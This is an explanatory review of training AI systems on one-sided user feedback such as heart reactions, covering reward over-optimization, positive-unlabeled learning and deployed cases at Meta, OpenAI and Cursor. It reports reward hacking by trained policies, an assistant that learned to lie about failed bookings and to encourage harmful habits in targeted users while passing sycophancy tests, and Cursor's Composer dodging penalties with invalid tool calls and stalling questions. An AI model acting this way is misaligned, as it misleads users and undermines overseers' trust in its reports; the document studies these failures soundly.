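- Scores above 1,000 occur once in a million replies. A policy that gives such replies 1% of the time raises the average score by more than 10, at a KL divergence of 0.08.
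- Scores above 100,000 occur once in ten billion replies. A policy that gives such replies 0.01% of the time also raises the average by more than 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.0013.

In this way, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence while nearly all its replies stay the same, so its true value stays about the same too. If instead errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

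The heavy-tailed failure cannot occur if the reward is a predicted probability of a heart, because that never exceeds 1. It could occur if the company used the model's raw score before converting it to a probability. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring text and found sequences so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13, while raising the average score by only about 0.02.

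Independence is the less secure assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution, but errors occur only for options with true values between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre options, so stricter selection eventually stops raising true value. They suggest that a dependence like this explains why earlier experiments found over-optimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

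El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had also traced the difference between useless and harmful over-optimization to the tails of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In one of their examples, errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones occur mostly where true value is low. Selecting for a high score then drives true value to its minimum. In another, true value G and error ξ follow a joint normal distribution. Among options with a score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

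m × [Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)] / Var(G + ξ).

They assume that true value varies more than the error, which makes this positive. Without that assumption, a strong enough negative covariance makes it negative, even with light tails.

We can apply this formula to hearts by taking logarithms. Since ln q(x) = ln p(x) + ln e(x), the logarithm of approval is the true value and the logarithm of propensity is the error. Approval cannot exceed 100%, so a normal distribution can describe ln p(x) only over part of its range, but the formula is still informative there. Under SCAR, ln e(x) is constant, so the fraction is 1 and selecting for hearts selects equally for approval. Now suppose ln p(x) has a variance of 1, ln e(x) has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5 because people react least to the kinds of reply they most approve of. The fraction is then (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25, so selecting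 for more hearts lowers approval. The company would observe only that ln q(x) has a variance of 2. It would observe the same variance if propensity were constant and ln p(x) had a variance of 2, but selecting for hearts would then select equally for approval.

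## Experiments with policies trained on endorsements

A company whose only feedback is hearts can't check whether more hearts have brought more approval. Researchers can check this in experiments where they know the true reward, hide it from the learner and then use it to score the policy. Most of the studies below date from 2019 to 2024 and are early demonstrations with simulated robots or small language models.

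### The positive-unlabeled risk

Xu and Denil first released their robot experiments in 2019. They wanted a classifier that separates success from failure, but they had only expert demonstrations and an unlabeled record of the robot's own attempts. With known failures as well, they could have minimized the usual average loss,

αL_P(1) + (1 − α)L_N(0).

Here L_P(1) is the average loss on successes when the correct answer is 1, and L_N(0) is the average loss on failures when the correct answer is 0. The second term seems to require known failures. But a share α of the unlabeled cases are successes and the rest are failures, so treating every unlabeled case as a failure gives an average loss of

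L_U(0) = αL_P(0) + (1 − α)L_N(0).

Solving this for the term with the failures and substituting it into the first formula gives the *PU risk*:

αL_P(1) + L_U(0) − αL_P(0).

Demonstrations, unlabeled attempts and a value for α are enough to compute this loss. On average it equals the usual loss if α is correct and the demonstrations are a fair sample of the successes.

A flexible neural network can make this formula fail by memorizing the demonstrations. Suppose it gives every demonstration a score of 0.99 and every unlabeled attempt 0.01, and α is 0.5. With the logarithmic loss, L_U(0) is 0.01 and L_P(0) is 4.61, so L_U(0) − αL_P(0) is about −2.3. That difference is supposed to estimate the loss on failures, which cannot be negative. More extreme scores would lower the difference further, so training encourages memorization.

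Xu and Denil therefore used a correction that Kiryo and colleagues published in 2017, the *non-negative PU risk*:

αL_P(1) + max(−β, L_U(0) − αL_P(0)),

where β is a small tolerance. Whenever the difference falls below −β, the algorithm adjusts the classifier in the direction that raises it again.

With β = 0, L_U(0) must be at least αL_P(0). If all the demonstrations score 0.99, roughly a fraction α of the unlabeled attempts must also score 0.99. The assumed α therefore largely determines how many attempts count as successes. Which attempts count depends on the classifier's inductive bias, as Xu and Denil pointed out in the first version of their paper.

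### Imitating experts at walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks. In the first, a two-legged figure had to walk forward. In the others, a robot arm had to lift a banana from a tray of objects or stack a red cube on a blue one. The learned rewards took camera images as input. The experts provided 50 demonstrations for walking, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking.

Standard adversarial imitation treats everything the agent does as a failure, so once the agent starts to succeed, the classifier can distinguish its behavior from the expert's only by irrelevant details. On the lifting task, the standard classifier gave lower and lower scores to held-out expert demonstrations, while the PU classifier still recognized all of them.

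All the methods came close to the expert at walking. The non-negative PU method also came close at lifting, and it outperformed standard imitation at stacking but fell short of the best possible performance. On both arm tasks, however, its performance eventually levelled off and declined.

The assumed class prior had a large effect on the lifting task. When it was too low, the classifier scored everything as a failure, and when it was too high, it scored everything as a success. A prior of 0.5 produced the best policy. Xu and Denil established this using known failures and the true reward, which a laboratory with only demonstrations would not have.

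The right value of α also changes during training, because it is the share of successes in the agent's own record. If the agent's success rate rises from 5% to 90%, a fixed value of 0.5 is far too high at the start and far too low at the end. Xu and Denil noted that α should rise as the policy improves, but they kept it fixed. They suspected that the constantly changing data contributed to the late decline.

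By the end of training on the lifting task, the classifier labeled about half of the agent's experience as successful, in line with the assumed share of 0.5. This is weak evidence that half of it really was successful, because the non-negative risk pushes the classifier towards that share anyway.

### Exploiting a reward with gaps in its coverage

In a second set of experiments in the same paper, Xu and Denil trained a plain reward model on images labeled with the true numerical reward instead of one-sided feedback. The images came from policies at every stage of training, from random movement to full competence, so they showed bad behaviour as well as good. But the model had labels for only 50 or 200 attempts, and many situations never appeared in them, so the exploits that followed involved untried behaviour.

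| Task | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Walking | Hold a walking pose without moving |
| Lifting | Keep the gripper out of the camera's view after dropping the banana |
| Stacking | Block the camera's view of all the objects |

The plain model gave high rewards for all three. Xu and Denil then added a PU classifier to detect situations unlike the labeled ones and set their reward to zero. With this addition, policies did about as well at lifting as policies trained on the true reward, and they learned to stack the cubes. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models helped with walking at first, but the policy soon got worse because all the models were unreliable in the same situations.

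Setting doubtful rewards to zero works here because rewards in these tasks are never negative, so the policy gains nothing by seeking out unfamiliar situations. However, good behaviour that looks unfamiliar also gets no reward.

### Learning from stored attempts

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy trains on a fixed record of attempts, without trying anything out. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) used the PU risk in this setting in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They had 8,000 recorded attempts at each of four robot-arm tasks, about a quarter of them successful. They chose 161 to 298 successes per task as demonstrations and removed the rewards from all the recordings. The table shows the average true reward on two of the tasks, where an attempt lasts 400 steps and earns 1 for each step in which the task is solved.

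| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 103 | 210 |
| Imitate demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with PU | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The PU reward worked well even though Żołna and colleagues fixed α at 0.5, about twice the share of successful attempts. It also made the policy less sensitive to bad data. When they doubled the data for a walking task by adding only poor attempts, the PU method's score went from 829 to 836, while the score for imitating everything fell from 396 to 248. On a harder running task, though, the PU method's score fell by 27%.

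These policies had little opportunity to exploit the learned reward. The algorithm imitates a recorded action only if it estimates that the action is better than what the policy would do, so the policy stays close to recorded behaviour. When Żołna and colleagues used a learned reward with an algorithm that lacked this restriction, the policy earned almost nothing. Propensity could not mislead the learner either, because Żołna and colleagues had picked the demonstrations at random from the successes.

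### Giving unlabeled data a reward of zero

Coding silence as zero did badly on the Slide task but can work surprisingly well. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) added a large unlabeled dataset to a small one labeled with true rewards, and gave every unlabeled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible. In the table, higher scores are better.

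| Task and data | Without unlabeled data | Unlabeled data with zero rewards | Unlabeled data with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, expert labeled data | 17.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Large maze, expert labeled data | 0.7 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Hopping, mediocre labeled and expert unlabeled data | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Hopping, mediocre labeled and random unlabeled data | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

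A model trained to predict the missing rewards scored 0 in both mazes. Setting the missing rewards to zero worked even in experiments where a robot learned several tasks and most of the zeros were wrong, since about 60% of the unlabeled data succeeded at the task in question.

Yu and colleagues explain that setting unknown rewards to zero can only lower them, so no recorded behaviour looks better than it is. A reward predictor, however, overestimates some behaviour, and training then pushes the policy toward that behaviour.

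The share of steps with labels has the same effect here as propensity does for hearts. When the labeled and unlabeled data have the same mix of behaviour, all rewards shrink by the same factor, as under SCAR, but when the mix differs, the order of the rewards can change.

Zeros did lower the score in the last row of the table. Adding the random data with their true rewards raised the score from 28.7 to 38.9, so the false zeros must have caused the drop to 9.9. Keeping only the most promising unlabeled steps brought the score back to 33.2. A later paper, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), returns to estimating the missing rewards.

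The third row is harder to explain by the rewards alone. All the expert data had a reward of zero, yet the policy learned to hop like an expert. The algorithm was designed to stay close to its data, nearly all of which came from an expert.

### Succeeding with the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained about 16,000 agents. On many datasets, the policies still performed well, and some outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

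This happens only if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it treats anything outside its data as very bad, and if staying within the data happens to require good behaviour. For instance, recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, so the robot has to stay upright to stay within the data.

Pessimism supplies the missing comparison between taking another step and stopping, and it can keep the robot hopping even when the reward penalizes every hop. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every step outside the data. Leaving the data is then worth −1/0.01 = −100. If the reversed reward gives −0.8 for every good hop, hopping forever is worth −80, so the robot keeps hopping.

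The effect disappeared when the data offered many ways to survive. In the datasets for a running robot called HalfCheetah, every attempt lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. Policies trained on one of these datasets, which combined attempts with scores from 0 to nearly 100, got worse as the reward became more wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that even the right reward may not help if the data favours behaviour that the user doesn't want.

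A chat log probably resembles the HalfCheetah data. It contains flattery, correct answers and refusals, so a policy can stay within the log and still choose flattery. Pessimism can protect against untried behaviour, but the reward still determines which of the recorded replies the policy favours.

Wrong rewards often work on tasks such as hopping, so a good hopping score in the earlier results is weak evidence of a learned reward's quality. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control. The results of Żołna and colleagues are more informative, because changing the reward on the Slide task changed the score from 58 to 214.

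### Language models and susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy that could reach harmful behaviour, which some of the feedback favoured. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, and used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

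| Setting | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users want support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk them out of it |
| Users are unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Users ask political questions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

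In each round, training made replies from the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and replies from the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. This feedback is two-sided, unlike hearts. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues trained only on the best-rated conversations and found similar results, though learning was slower and less reliable. So the assistant could learn harmful behaviour from positive examples alone, and adding dislikes did not prevent this.

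The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown it outside the third setting. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then had only some of the users with harmful habits, the "susceptible" ones, give such feedback. They also gave the assistant notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

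A small minority can have this effect because the assistant can treat each user differently. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. An assistant that cannot tell the users apart gets better ratings from encouragement only if more than about 56% of users are susceptible. An assistant that can tell them apart gets better ratings by encouraging the susceptible ones, however few there are.

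The clue to a user's type can be arbitrary. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to tell them apart by colour. In another, both types began with identical messages, so the assistant had to distinguish them during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

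Such targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

Neither silence nor propensity contributes to these failures. The susceptible users sincerely approve of the encouragement, and the users with failed bookings approve because they believe a false statement. Even a company that knew p(x) exactly would reward both replies, because users can approve of a reply when they rate it without benefiting from it.

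The experiment does not show how common such feedback is, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give it and made the booking tool fail every time. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines a deliberate version of the problem, in which people who can only rate a model's outputs use their ratings to change its responses to all users.

Evidence from real people suggests a weaker pull towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people compared replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so the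 pull depends heavily on who gives the feedback and how researchers collect it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small language model on scores from an automated judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the instructions suppressed them. The researchers had selected these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

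### Which premise each study tests

These studies mostly assume the first premise of the exploitation argument, that the data leave some rewards undetermined, and test the other three. None was designed to vary how readily people endorse while holding their approval constant.

| Study | Premise tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Denil, graded rewards | The learned reward is too high for untried behaviour | True of the plain model; the PU classifier largely corrected it |
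| Żołna and colleagues | The policy can reach untried behaviour | Mostly false, because the policy imitates recorded actions |
| Yu and colleagues | The learned reward is too high for unlabeled behaviour | False with zero rewards, though underestimates can still do harm |
| Li and colleagues | The policy can reach behaviour outside the data, and a wrong reward does harm | Often false for a pessimistic learner, unless the data contain many ways to survive |
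| Williams and colleagues | The policy can reach harmful behaviour that users endorse | True, even when few users endorse it |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Feedback overrates inappropriate agreement | True in some human data, and the effect of training was small |

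## Rewards from user reactions in deployed systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or news stories to show each user, and they have learned from one-sided feedback for much longer than chat assistants have. Most of their data are clicks. A user who hasn't clicked on an item may have disliked it, overlooked it or never been shown it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls the last problem *exposure bias*. It also describes *position bias*, the extra attention that items near the top of a page get, whatever their relevance. An item the system never showed is untried behaviour. An item far down the page has a low propensity, because even people who would like it may not scroll that far.

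Position bias is a rare case in which researchers have varied propensity and measured approval separately. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular page, each with ten posts. Participants had two minutes to select up to three posts they wanted to read more about. Everyone saw the same posts, but the researchers rotated the order so that each post appeared at different ranks. Participants then rated some of the posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality.

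Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 reduced its odds of selection by about 40%. If 30% of people would select a post at the top, about 20% would select it at ranks 6–10. The ratings did not differ significantly by rank, and participants rarely named rank as a reason for their choices. A recommender that learned from these selections without correcting for rank would overrate the posts it had already put first and keep them there. The effect may be larger or smaller on a live feed, where users don't have to select anything.

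Clicks are also weaker evidence of approval than hearts, because people click before they read. Several studies have compared engagement with what users say they want:

- *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds based on young adults' stated preferences resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than a random ordering did.
- Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to out-groups, compared with a chronological feed.
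- Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied six months of logs from a news app. Users' stated preferences matched their clicks better than chance, but covered only some of the categories they read most.

These gaps show that clicks and statements measure different things, but not which is closer to approval, since people may also say they want news they would find dull.

### Training Meta's assistant on hearts

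Han and colleagues drew on this work when they trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions from users. To leave a heart, a user presses and holds a message, then selects the heart. They collected a million examples, each containing a reply, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns. They labeled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, so replies without a heart counted as negative examples.

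Hearts are so rare that Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with hearts from about 0.1% to 10% of the training data before training a small language model to predict whether a reply would get one. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every reply, which changes the model's scores but not their order. On later conversations, the model scored a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

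Next, they trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. All three also used a helpfulness reward (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3), both learned from expert annotators. In training, they repeatedly sampled four replies to a prompt and reinforced the best one, with a KL penalty. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

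| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million messages, and the aggressive version received about 280 more. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version.

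Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. These figures come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users in the live test. The percentages mean little because the score has an arbitrary zero, and adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% drop into 2%. The score difference behind the 16% drop, 0.25, is more informative. On the scale usually used to train such models, it means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

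The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

The heart reward also gave some valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the safety reward to protect refusals. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

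### Predicting the farewells

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. By the covariance formula, a feature that correlates with higher rewards becomes more common, so Han and colleagues could have predicted the direction of the drift before training.

They could not have predicted its size this way. The moderate version multiplied the odds of "bye" by 2.8. If tripling the weight on hearts tripled the optimization pressure, the formula would multiply the odds by 2.8³, or about 22, and "bye" would appear in 14% of the aggressive version's messages. It actually appeared in 2.8%. The formula assumes that training finds the exact maximum of a single reward minus a KL penalty, but this training balanced three rewards and chose among only four replies at a time. Choosing once among four replies can raise a share of 0.72% to at most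 2.8%. That matches the aggressive version's share, but training repeated the choice many times, so the match may be a coincidence.

Even the predicted direction depends on a comparison that the training data don't provide. The formula compares different replies to the same prompt, while the rates of hearts for "bye" come from different conversations. Suppose that a tenth of all messages answer a user's goodbye, that users put hearts on 0.2% of these regardless of content, and that "bye" appears only in these messages. If the average rate is 0.1%, messages with "bye" get hearts at twice the average rate, yet adding "bye" to a reply to a goodbye doesn't make a heart more likely.

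For at least some prompts, the learned reward evidently favoured replies that said farewell over others to the same prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the assistant, and the higher-scoring reply wishes them a wonderful day and ends the conversation. A company could check for this before training by having the current model write many replies to each prompt and comparing the scores of those with and without "bye". Shapira and colleagues did the same for agreement with false beliefs.

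Features can also become more common when they are removed from the reward model's input. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the training of Meta's social chat characters. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Emoji use may also have risen because emojis accompanied warm wording that scored well.

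### More approval or more reactions

Farewells account for little of the rise in hearts. Even if saying "bye" really doubles the chance of a heart, the extra farewells would raise the total by only about 2%, while the aggressive version raised it by 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users already gave the most hearts.

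The live test therefore shows that training moved the assistant towards features that often receive hearts, but not whether users approved of more replies or only reacted to more of them. The 28% increase could even mean that approval fell by 10% while propensity rose by 42%. The lower helpfulness scores suggest that the replies got worse by the annotators' standards, but Han and colleagues chose hearts because annotators and users may want different things.

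Their argument that hearts measure satisfaction rests partly on retention. Among new users, a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts. Thumbs-up ratings had a weaker association, and thumbs-down ratings were associated with lower retention.

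The association between hearts and retention is some evidence that people who give hearts are satisfied with the assistant. But the regression compares users, and someone who likes the assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often. It doesn't show that a reply with more hearts is better than one with fewer. The association is also small at realistic heart rates. The aggressive version raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points, which would correspond to an increase of about 0.02% in the odds of retention.

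Han and colleagues also support their case with evidence that the reward model predicts hearts well. They used it to score the replies of ten earlier versions of the assistant to 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in heart rates during live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. This is strong evidence that the model can estimate the endorsement rate q(x), at least on average over many replies. But it isn't evidence about p(x), because a perfect predictor of hearts would achieve the same correlation whether approval or propensity caused the differences in heart rates.

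None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation is also little evidence of how well the prediction holds up under optimization. In the versions that were trained on hearts, the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Selecting for high predicted scores would produce a gap in this direction, but sampling error could also explain it.

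### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

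One-sided feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because users could express disapproval. Thumbs-down ratings only discourage flattery if the people who receive it dislike it and rate it down. Ratings are also optional, so the propensity to rate still matters, and it can differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 2% of replies get a thumbs-up and 1% get a thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate a reply, users approve of 67% of replies. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate, the figure is 89%. If satisfied users are four times as likely to rate, it is 33%.

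Propensity, too, is probably only part of the explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users in the live test had preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. This resembles the experiments with simulated users, where the users sincerely approved of replies that were bad for them. It also weakens the retention-based argument for hearts, since a sycophantic model can raise retention too.

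Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the favourable user data. After the release, many users complained about the flattery. Complaints are also a selected sample, so they don't show what most users thought.

OpenAI's account does not establish how much the user ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed the model's memory and added newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that the teams had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic.

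### Later systems trained on user reactions

Nie and colleagues tested several user reactions as rewards for Meta's chat characters, including hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They decided that models of these reactions were unsuitable for direct optimization, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed, so the model favoured long answers over questions.
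- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict reactions by recognizing the use.
- The model relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

As the last two problems show, a model can predict hearts more accurately by recognizing happy users, but this doesn't help it choose between two replies to the same user. Some of the 85% accuracy of Meta's earlier heart model may have come from such clues.

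Nie and colleagues therefore made annotators' comparisons the main reward. They used predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations only as extra scores for ranking the replies the model learned from.

Annotators' comparisons did not prevent over-optimization. The reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the live test, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They measure success by engagement, so even the versions that passed may have increased use more than approval.

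A reaction is easier to interpret when users can hardly avoid giving one. The code editor Cursor suggests edits that a programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Someone who sees a suggestion and keeps typing has usually rejected it, so propensity is close to 1 and the acceptance rate is close to the approval rate. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should make one only when p is above 0.25.

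This reward has a meaningful zero point, because the developers decided how likely acceptance must be to justify an interruption. The model they trained with a more complicated version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

Cursor also trains Composer, its agent for larger programming tasks, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that can release a new version every five hours. In live tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

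Composer also found two ways to avoid negative rewards. Agents use tool calls to read files or run programs, and the developers had originally discarded examples in which these calls were invalid. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers then counted these examples as failures, so invalid calls no longer avoided a negative reward.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which earned no reward but avoided the penalty for bad code. The developers noticed that it was making far fewer edits and changed the reward. Training on hearts had the opposite effect on Meta's assistant, which asked half as many follow-up questions because it could instead close with a cheerful message, which often earned a heart.

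## What caution and further feedback can repair

Cursor's developers could correct Composer because they saw what it was avoiding and could attach a negative reward to it. A company that has only hearts has no negative signal, but it can still limit how far the policy follows the learned reward or collect some of the information that hearts leave out.

### Staying close to the data

Limits on the policy work best against untried behaviour. Under a KL penalty, making a reply common is penalized more if it was rare to begin with. Suppose farewells make up 10% of the starting policy's replies. Raising them to half of all replies produces a KL divergence of about 0.5. Raising a kind of reply that starts at one in a million to half produces a divergence of about 6.2. A company that allows a divergence of 1 therefore keeps the rare kind below 10% of replies, however high it scores, though 10% would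 be far too often for a command that deletes the user's files. Under the same limit, the policy could still raise farewells to 69%.

Pessimistic offline training lowers the scores themselves. The learner subtracts a margin from its estimate for each behaviour, and the margin is larger when there is less data on that behaviour. Behaviour with no data gets the lowest possible value.

In the earlier example, 1,000 replies have a true endorsement rate of 1% and are shown ten times each, while one reply has a rate of 3% and is shown a million times. A single lucky heart gives one of the 1,000 replies an observed rate of 10%. If the company instead scores each reply by a lower limit on its rate that holds with 95% confidence, a reply with one heart in ten showings scores 0.5%, and the well-tested reply scores 2.97%. But about four of the 1,000 replies will have two hearts and score 3.7%, so one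 of these would still win. The company therefore needs a higher confidence level when it compares many replies. At 99.99%, a reply with two hearts in ten showings scores 0.15%, well below the well-tested reply.

Both methods treat a better answer that nobody has tried just as they treat a dangerous one. They also do little about behaviour that is common in the data, such as flattery in a chat log.

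### The worst case for behaviour in the data

More data shrink the margin for sampling error, but they don't identify propensity. A cautious company might therefore be pessimistic about everything the hearts can't determine, as well as sampling error, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case approval.

If the policy π gives reply x with probability π(x), its average approval is Σ π(x)p(x). Without further assumptions, each p(x) can lie anywhere between q(x) and 1, whatever the others are. The average is lowest when every p(x) equals q(x), so

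max over π of [min over p of Σ π(x)p(x)] = max over π of Σ π(x)q(x).

The right-hand side is the endorsement rate, which the company was already maximizing when it coded silence as 0. In the worst case, everyone who approves of a reply endorses it, so every silent user is dissatisfied and the reply with the most hearts is the best one.

In the log with hearts on 4% of farewells, 2% of factual answers and no refusals, worst-case optimization chooses farewells, which guarantees an approval rate of at least 4%. If users actually approve of 50% of farewells and 80% of answers, the company gives up 30 percentage points of approval for that guarantee.

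Even this guarantee needs two conditions. First, endorsement has to imply approval. If 2% of users tap the heart by accident, the hearts on factual answers may not prove that anyone approved of them. Second, people have to respond to a reply under the new policy as they did in the log. For example, someone who liked a farewell at the end of a conversation may be annoyed by the same farewell in the middle.

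People may also endorse good behaviour less often once they expect it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy called diminishing returns, in which the trainer gradually gives less praise for good actions as the learner adopts them. Suppose users put hearts on 4% of correct answers at first and on 1% once correct answers are routine. They may approve of correct answers as much as before, but a company that retrains on the new log will now prefer flattery that gets hearts 2% of the time.

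### Choosing when many rewards fit

Most reward-learning methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, this means choosing the x that minimizes the largest value of L(r, x) over all the rewards that fit the data.

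One example is a simulated road with balls, squares and triangles on it. Alice gives each kind of object a value that the learner doesn't know, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers an agent that always moves right to one that always moves left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, leave open every difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so they don't settle which agent Alice prefers. The midpoint, 0.20, cannot be wrong by more than 0.82, while an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could give an error of 1.64. The worst-case error of 0.82 also measures how uninformative the feedback is.

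With hearts, the same calculation gives an even less useful result. The approval rate for farewells minus the rate for answers could be anything from −96 percentage points (4% against 100%) to 98 (100% against 2%). The midpoint is 1 point in favour of farewells, with a worst-case error of 97.

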